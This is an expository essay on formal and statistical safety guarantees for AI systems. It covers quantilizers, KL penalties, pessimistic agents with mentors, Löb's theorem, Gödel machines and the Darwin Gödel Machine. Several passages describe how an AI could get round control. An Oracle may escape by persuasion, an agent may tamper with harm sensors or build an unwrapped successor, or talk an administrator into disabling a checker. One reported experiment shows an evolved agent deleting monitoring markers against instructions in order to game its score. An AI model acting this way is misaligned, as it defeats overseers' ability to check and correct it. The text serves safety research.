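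The theorem covers only the most cautious settings in this experiment. Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so 95 percent confidence requires α below 0.00005, and an α above 0.001 gives no guarantee. With a large α, the system usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

As with probabilistic shields, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If each choice can carry up to a 10 percent risk of death, the chance of dying within 25 choices can reach 93 percent. The agent died often even under the system that had access to the hidden list.

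Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before anyone could use the method in practice. The agent might be unable to do much if simple but overcautious theories remain credible. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and its errors could be dangerous, especially if the agent learned to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The agent might also tamper with whatever records harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" make the same predictions until the sensor fails, so with a small enough α, both probably stay in K. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system can then block the first attempt.

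### Answers from a vetted list

People don't have to predict consequences while the system runs if they do all the predicting beforehand. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an *Oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. It assumes that the Oracle wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would eventually get it released, for instance by persuading someone. One of the paper's two solutions is a *low-bandwidth Oracle*, which can only choose from a limited set of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe.

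Suppose doctors list eight acceptable treatments for a patient and let an AI choose one. If the doctors are right about all eight, the worst possible result is an acceptable treatment that isn't the best one. The software only has to check that the AI's answer is on the list, so the consequence-level guarantee has become an output-level guarantee. It holds even if the AI is hostile and far more intelligent than the doctors.

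Restricting a system to a list of vetted answers limits how much each answer can convey. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, because n answers can distinguish at most n cases. A choice among eight treatments carries at most 3 bits, and a choice among 1,024 answers carries at most 10. Each further bit doubles the number of answers to vet. If vetting takes a minute per answer, a 10-bit list takes about 17 hours and a 30-bit list takes about 2,000 years. A page of English contains well over a thousand bits, so nobody could vet all the pages that an AI might write.

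An output of only a few bits can still be very useful. Choosing the best of 1,024 safe drug candidates for a trial takes only 10 bits, but it could require more knowledge of biology than anyone has. The limit does rule out explanations, essays and programs, along with any useful answer that nobody thought to include among the options, so it reduces a system's generality much more than its intelligence.

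The vetting must also account for who receives an answer and which answers came before it. Even if "yes" and "no" are each harmless, 200 yes-or-no answers carry up to 200 bits, enough to spell out a short message that nobody has vetted.

### Evidence from the road

Cars can't work from a vetted list of journeys, and no company can prove that its driverless cars will never injure anyone. The case for letting them drive rests instead on how often they crash. Through June 2026, the taxis of the American company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

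| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures count every such crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault. Roughly half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Even if a car drove perfectly, no one could guarantee that nobody would ever get hurt, because another driver could still hit it from behind.

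Waymo describes limits to the comparison. The company raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and this share may differ between cities. The human figures also leave out freeways. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, so the average may not hold in a new city.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the general conclusion. It found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers' rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although Waymo's rate was higher than theirs in Austin.

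Records like these support a statistical guarantee only for driving that resembles the past. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. They also suggest that a car that has driven a million miles without needing intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without one. For 95 percent confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure.

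The lower the acceptable risk, the more testing is needed. To show with the same confidence that a system causes fewer than one catastrophe per billion hours, a developer would have to run it for three billion hours without one. A million copies could do this in about four months, but running them would expose the world to the risk being measured. Waymo could measure its injury rate because it kept operating through about 180 injury crashes. A developer could not measure the rate of a failure that causes permanent ruin, as in Trap, in this way, because testing could not continue after the first one.

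## Guarantees borrowed from a trusted policy

The case for Waymo's cars rests on a comparison with human drivers, whose risks people already accept. A designer can use a similar comparison to constrain an AI as it chooses its actions, by picking a *trusted policy*, such as the habits of competent people, and limiting how far the AI may depart from it. This doesn't require predicting what each action will do, and the designer sets the tradeoff between guarantee and capability explicitly by choosing how large a departure to allow.

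### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarised it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks possible actions by their estimated usefulness and picks at random from the best fraction q of what the trusted policy would do. With q = 0.1, it acts as the trusted policy does in the tenth of cases it rates most useful. With q = 1, it only imitates the trusted policy, and as q approaches zero, it comes to pick the top-rated action that policy could ever take.

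Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops the worse actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound also covers harms nobody has thought of.

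No other rule with the same bound does better by the agent's own estimate. If a rule took some action a with probability above D(a)/q, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound, so every action's probability must be at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer does best within these limits because it gives the best actions their maximum probability first.

### How much capability a given q allows

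Suppose the usefulness of the trusted policy's actions follows a normal distribution. The average action in the best fraction q then exceeds the trusted policy's average by the following amounts:

| q | Largest multiple of the trusted policy's cost | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

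The first tenfold increase in permitted cost adds almost two standard deviations, and each later one adds less than one. The gains are larger if the trusted policy occasionally does far better than a normal distribution would predict.

The inequality limits successes as well as harms. If the trusted policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of a given success, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. In the proof search described earlier, with 30 steps and ten plausible options at each, a policy that picks at random finds the proof once in 10^30 attempts, and the quantilizer finds it at most once in 10^28. Quantilizers can therefore do familiar work well, but they can't reliably reach results that the trusted policy would almost never produce.

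*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one of them, a pinball player could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw every time. Quantilizers and plain imitation of the human demonstrations both avoided this. On a hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since the best 1 percent of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games.

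The pinball result is awkward because pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the flawed reward can underestimate an action's true value. The trained networks also only approximated a quantilizer, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to them.

### Many decisions

If the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a risk of at most one in ten thousand per decision. Over ten thousand decisions, these bounds add up to 1, so they guarantee nothing. The trusted policy's risk over the same period is about 1 percent.

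Adding up the risks also assumes that harm comes from single decisions. Suppose an assistant writes 100 emails, and people open half of these emails with "Hi" and half with "Hello". A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can pick whichever greeting it ranks higher each time, so its greetings can spell out any 100-bit message. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the trusted policy, but a person would produce that particular pattern about once in 10^30 attempts. If the pattern triggers something harmful, the bound for single emails doesn't limit that harm.

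The designer can instead quantilize whole plans. With q = 0.1, the AI picks from the best tenth of the trusted policy's possible plans for the entire job, and the expected cost is at most ten times the trusted policy's, even if the cost depends on how decisions combine. This gives up a lot of capability. If the job consists of 10,000 independent decisions, choosing from the best tenth each time gains about 17,500 standard deviations of a single decision. Choosing from the best tenth of whole plans gains only about 175, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a long plan, leaving even the best tenth of plans only slightly above average.

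*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) limits the total cost in another way. At each step, the software adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of letting the trusted policy finish the run. If the sum reaches the budget, the trusted policy takes over permanently. This keeps the expected total, with later costs given less weight, within budget however long the run is. But the estimate comes from a learned model of the environment, which a quantilizer doesn't need.

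### Setting the limit from data

A designer still has to choose q. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) replace this choice with a measurement. They start with a policy optimised for performance, cap each action's probability at r times its probability under the safe policy, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. To choose r, they estimate the capped policy's failure rate from recorded actions and outcomes, giving more weight to actions that this policy would take more often. They raise r step by step and stop before the estimate exceeds the user's limit α.

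For failures scored between 0 and 1, the expected failure rate is then at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen r would change if one recorded case were different. The experiments use approximate weights, so the theorem covers them only approximately.

Because this method measures failures, it doesn't have to assume the worst about every departure from the safe policy. In one test, a small language model designed sequences for a simplified protein engineering task. Without a limit, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80 percent. Loose limits, which still allowed more than 60 percent to be invalid, slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Some of the access rules on tool calls also improved capability.

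The guarantee holds on average across situations, and it may fail if the mix of situations changes. It is also of little use against rare catastrophes, because the calculation includes an allowance of at least 1/(n + 1) for the next, unseen action, where n is the number of recorded cases. Certifying a risk of one in a million therefore takes about a million cases.

### Divergence penalties in language models

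Developers of language models use a related method when they train a model with rewards. They subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the new model and the *base model* from which training started. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*,

KL(π, D) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/D(a)),

where π is the new policy and D the base. Its unit is the nat. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why some such penalty is necessary: training on the reward alone makes a model collapse towards a few high-scoring outputs.

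With a penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy gives each output x a probability proportional to D(x) × exp(R(x)/λ), where R is the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, uses this formula to show how errors in the reward carry over into the policy. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the base, and a faulty reward rates the worse one 0.5 higher. With λ = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the worse output e⁵ (about 148) times as often as the better one.

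If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this ideal policy makes no output more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as before. For λ = 0.1 that is about 22,000, so the penalty works like a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000. But training doesn't reliably find the ideal policy, and a limit on the divergence alone is a much weaker guarantee. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats from its trusted policy and can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most 0.01 percent. Another policy with the same divergence can raise it to 38 percent, because KL divergence is an average and allows a few actions to become far more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that a KL limit keeps cheating rare only if the limit is small and the base model rarely cheats.

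Sampling from the base model avoids this weakness. In *best-of-n* sampling, the base model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the one with the highest score. The chance of returning any given answer is at most n times its probability under the base model, so expected cost rises at most n-fold. The chosen answer scores higher than an ordinary answer with probability n/(n + 1), or 99 percent for n = 99. However, *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports that errors in the scoring model can reduce true quality by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of n.

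These penalties also limit how much training can improve the model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if neither the base policy nor the reward is good enough, staying close to the base keeps performance low, while relaxing the penalty lets the model exploit the reward's flaws. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers. This made the KL penalty unnecessary in its experiments, but that is an empirical result about particular models.

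### When the base is only an imitation

A base language model is a predictor trained on what people wrote. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an AI system's behavior close to such a predictor doesn't ensure that it stays close to how those people would behave.

Suppose people never press a certain button, but the predictor assigns a 0.5 percent chance to their pressing it. The predictor is still an excellent imitation, with a divergence of only 0.005 nats. A policy that presses the button 0.5 percent of the time has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people. A quantilizer with the predictor as its base has the same problem, since with q = 0.005 it could press the button every time.

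Their main theorem shows that this gets worse in new situations. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until some simple event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts actions that maximise the agent's reward.
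2. The twin's program is only slightly longer, say by Δ bits, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. The event has never happened, so no amount of training data can distinguish the two.
4. When it does happen, the predictor still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of about 2^(−Δ) or more. The agent can switch to that behaviour at a one-time cost of about Δ bits of divergence.

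If Δ is 100 bits, or 69 nats, an agent that goes on to write a million tokens diverges by less than 0.0001 nats per token on average. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before don't run out quickly.

Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. It was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Its base model was Mixtral, an open language model that also played the student. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all the divergence came from the agent's first few empty messages. With 10 nats the agent did this less consistently, but a language model that compared transcripts still preferred the base model's teaching 85 percent of the time.

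Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment illustrates only part of their argument and that present systems are too weak to show the full failure. The theorem proves that a harmful policy can fit within the limit, though ordinary training might never find it. The theorem is still a good reason not to treat a KL penalty as a safety guarantee for a very capable agent.

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps the hypotheses about the trusted people that are still credible, using the same rule that *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses to select theories. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. If three credible hypotheses give pressing the button probabilities of 1 percent, 0.5 percent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. As long as the true hypothesis is among them, the imitator gives no action a higher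 probability than the people would, so any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people.

The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. The probability that it asks approaches zero over time. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit a system that would otherwise be superhuman.

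### Pessimism and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent doesn't need a hand-written world model, but the true model must be among the countless ones it considers. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then finds the plan whose worst result across those models is best. If that result is worthless, the agent hands the decision to a *mentor*, such as a trusted person. It may also do so if it guesses that the mentor would do considerably better.

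The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For a given event E, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c depends on E and is smaller for events that are harder to describe. The proof again uses a twin. One of the agent's models matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. While E has not happened, no evidence counts against this twin, so with a large enough β it stays among the models that the agent consults. Any action that brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E or even think of it.

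The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999. The theorem applies to good events too, so a β that prevents the first engineered pandemic may also prevent the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor takes the decisive step.

Even so, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn from the same position, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

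In this example the agent improves on the mentor by choosing more consistently among things the mentor already does. Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. Such an agent can still be very skilled. A chess program restricted to moves that a club player might make could easily beat that player, because the best move is usually one the player would at least consider. However, the results don't limit how long the agent may take to reach the mentor's level, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

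A later paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), replaces the huge set of models with the assumption that whatever the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. With this assumption alone, an agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy also comes from a family simple enough to learn, there is an algorithm whose extra risk and rate of questions both approach zero.

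*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even where mistakes are permanent, as in the Trap example. Progress may be very slow. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, halving the guaranteed gap to the mentor takes about four million times as many steps.

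### New situations

All these methods depend on the trusted policy's behaviour in the situation at hand. If a person's usual response to an unfamiliar alarm has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has no useful bound. The person's good record in other situations doesn't change that, and the AI's own earlier actions may have led to the unfamiliar situation.

The same action can also be riskier when an AI takes it. A private investor can sell shares in a panic without much effect on the market, but an AI that manages a large part of the market could cause a crash by doing the same. The guarantee must therefore be based on the trusted policy's risk when the AI follows it, and there may be no record of anyone acting in the AI's position.

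Asking for help is the best answer to this objection, because a mentor can respond to the new situation itself. Cohen and Hutter add that the mentor doesn't have to recognise dangerous plans, as long as the mentor wouldn't carry them out. That is plausible for plans too complicated for a person to carry out by accident. But it relies on the mentor's past surroundings, and someone who has never run a power grid may black out a city with a simple first decision.

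An AI could escape all these limits by building another AI without them. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this if the trusted policy rarely does it. If people build an unrestricted AI in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one out of ten thousand. At an AI company, where staff launch new agents every day, the trusted policy offers no such protection.

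## Proof requirements on self-modification and successors

To keep an AI from building an unrestricted successor, its designers could forbid it to build anything, or to change its own code, unless it can first prove the result safe. This rule limits the system's capability because it must pass up every safe improvement that it can't prove safe. A theorem of mathematical logic also implies that a system following the rule in the most direct way can't even approve a copy of itself.

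### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system, that is, a set of axioms and rules of proof, and suppose it includes ordinary arithmetic. Numbers can encode proofs, so some sentences of S are about what S can prove. Write □P for "S proves P". Anyone who trusts S will accept □P → P, which says that if S proves P, then P is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that S itself can rarely prove this:

if S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

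So S can prove "if P is provable in S, then P" only if it already proves P. The argument uses three facts. First, whenever S proves P, it also proves □P. Second, S proves that if P → Q and P are both provable, so is Q. Third, S proves □P → □□P. Now suppose S proves □P → P.

1. By self-reference, there is a sentence L for which S proves L ↔ (□L → P).
2. If S proves L, it also proves □L → P and □L, and therefore P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so S proves □L → □P.
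3. Combined with □P → P, this means that S proves □L → P.
4. That is equivalent to L, so S proves L and therefore □L. By step 3, S proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", the theorem says that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action is safe. A considers building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same S. A can't check B's actions one by one in advance, because B is supposed to think of things that A can't. MIRI's *New report* (2015) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about successors in this abstract way. The natural argument is:

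1. B will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that B takes will be safe.

A person who trusts S would accept this argument, but A must carry it out in S, so S has to prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that every action is safe, including cutting the power to a hospital. If S is sound, A therefore can't complete the second step. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises even if B has no defect, and it arises equally when A decides whether to leave its own code running tomorrow.

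An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Sₙ₊₁ consist of Sₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Sₙ proves is true. An agent with S₁₀ can approve one with S₉, and so on down to S₀, which can't approve anything in this way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the obstacle as such a sequence of weaker and weaker theories. Each step loses little, since ordinary arithmetic is enough for most reasoning about programs. A designer could start the agent a billion levels up, but it could still rewrite itself only a fixed number of times.

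### Ways round the obstacle

An agent that simply assumes its successors' proofs are correct can put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe this *procrastination paradox* in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, and may wait if it can prove that the button will be pressed later. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later still. If tomorrow's proofs are correct, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits. The same reasoning works every day, so the agent never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this paradox alongside the Löbian obstacle: agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning, and may put off a task forever if they trust their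 future selves without a reason.

Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* avoids the descent by leaving the level unspecified. (According to a review published by Open Philanthropy, the idea is Fallenstein's and appeared at a conference in 2014.) In a simple version, all generations use the same system, which contains an unspecified whole number κ. Each agent must prove that nothing unsafe happens in the next κ steps. The system lets an agent conclude that whatever its successor proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The successor's proof therefore covers κ − 1 steps after the handover, so the agent only has to check the handover itself. The reasoning is sound for every κ because the claim is empty for κ = 0 and each later case follows from the one before.

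This suits safety properties, since any breach happens after finitely many steps. "Press the button eventually" is a liveness property, which can't be breached in any finite number of steps, so the designer would have to add a deadline.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to accept a conclusion, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, in which case the part that decides whether to act would never improve.

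Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and presents two that don't. These logics make self-reflection coherent, but they don't by themselves provide a rule for approving successors. Another approach replaces certainty with probabilities, so that a system can have nearly exact beliefs about its own beliefs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as only a partial workaround, and proposes only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

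According to *Embedded Agency*, the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough result. MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It studied proof-based agents because they were the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors. It is an open question whether the same obstacle affects agents that reason in other ways, and people who improve software without formal proofs don't seem to notice it.

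### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, the costs and rewards of actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher tries out new programs and proofs until it proves that

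utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing the search.

The machine then switches. The right-hand side includes the value of every better program that the search might find later, so a rewrite must also be better than waiting for those programs. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal for the given utility function, provided the axioms are consistent.

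A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Programmers constantly improve software by trying changes out, which makes it hard to accept Schmidhuber's defense that without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

The Löbian obstacle also affects rewrites that look easy, such as making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. Schmidhuber suggests that the benefit of this rewrite may be simple to prove, but a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are beneficial. The direct way to show that is to prove that the searcher's theorems are true.

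### Testing in place of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the self-rewriting but drop the proofs, reasoning that most changes cannot be proven beneficial in practice. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful to a coding agent, but one designed for a particular setup may confuse the agent in other setups, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

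Their system works as follows:

1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that gives it tools. Only the code will change.
2. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. The parent examines logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
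4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to larger sets.
5. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system had evolved the SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the new code also helped other models (percentage of SWE-bench tasks solved):

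| Model | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |

Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score. A rule that every change must immediately improve the score would have blocked them. A Gödel machine may accept a temporary loss, but only with a proof that the change will help in the long run, and such a proof is hard to imagine here. Nobody ran a version that required proofs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the requirement would lower the score, but an agent bound by it would probably have stayed close to 20 percent.

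Later systems go further in the same direction. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses agents by estimating how productive their whole line of descendants will be. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't edit the code that maintains the archive and selects parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the modification procedure editable.

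AI developers now use coding agents in their own research. Willison (2026) cites an OpenAI account of how these agents have changed its researchers' daily work. When this work produces a newly trained model, the model differs from its predecessor in billions of weights rather than a few hundred lines of code. Proving that the new model is better or safer is therefore even less feasible than proving the same of a code change.

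### Whether a certificate survives the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. Let Φ be the rule of change, so that program x becomes Φ(x). Suppose that the new program's behaviour depends only on the old one's, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. Then no algorithm can tell, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status under Φ is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

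Gumbau Mezquita infers that the question is undecidable even for programs already known to be safe, and that only narrow systems can therefore have a lasting certificate.

This inference has a gap, because the undecidable cases in the proof include programs that were unsafe to begin with. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every request, and the rewrite makes it answer only request 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every program that was safe before the rewrite.

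In a different example that fills the gap, a program counts as safe if it answers request 0, and the rewrite makes it handle request 0 the way it used to handle request 1. Knowing that the original program answers request 0 doesn't help determine whether it would ever finish with request 1, which is what decides whether the rewritten program is safe. The conclusion therefore holds for some rules for rewriting programs, but not all.

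It fails for a rule that lets the system M inside the wrapper W replace itself with anything but keeps W fixed, because the proof about W holds for any M. The whole system never stops evolving, and it can be as general as its permitted outputs allow. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if only certain changes are allowed, but adds that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. Here the system loses the ability to rewrite W. That matters if W's checker blocks too much, although M could still propose a better checker to its operators, with a proof that the new checker is sound.

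The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise either. The proof about W is an ordinary proof in S, and A only has to show that B is inside W, not that B reasons correctly. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which every change a program makes to itself must come with a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing.

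Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any scheme that tests behaviour on finitely many inputs can be evaded by some sequence of versions that passes the tests every time but misbehaves on other inputs. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks, including those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. W, by contrast, checks every output before release, whatever the input.

Another result is that an AI supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do must itself be general, so its own future behaviour is just as uncertain. Any supervisor added above it would have the same problem. But W's checker only has to judge one output at a time, and it doesn't modify itself.

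### Keeping the checker out of reach

The proof about the checker, W, assumes that M can't alter W. On a real computer, W is a file or a running process, and whether M can alter it depends on the operating system, the network and the staff. An agent that is allowed to send email might persuade an administrator to switch W off, using only messages that W approves. So the output-level guarantee lasts only as long as no permitted output leads to a change in W.

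An experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that hiding the checker isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The agent's code put special markers in the record whenever a tool ran. A hidden function looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate that the model had imitated a tool call.

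One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, while an agent that had made real progress on the problem scored 1.67. The first agent had removed the markers that the checking function needed to detect imitations from the record, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the model still imagined tool calls. The agents had no access to the checking function, but they could change the evidence it relied on. W avoids this weakness because its checker examines the output itself. If a monitor relies on logs, the logs need protection too.

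Engineers can make such tampering much harder. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, and they suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. The checker could also run on a separate machine or behind a verified operating-system core such as seL4. These measures all rely on assumptions about hardware and people. A Gödel machine also relies on assumptions, because its proofs start from axioms about its hardware and surroundings.

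A system can also leave W intact and build a successor outside any wrapper. The checker could reject every program that lacks its own wrapper, but it would then have to recognise a program in any form an output can take, including a plain English description that a contractor could turn into code.
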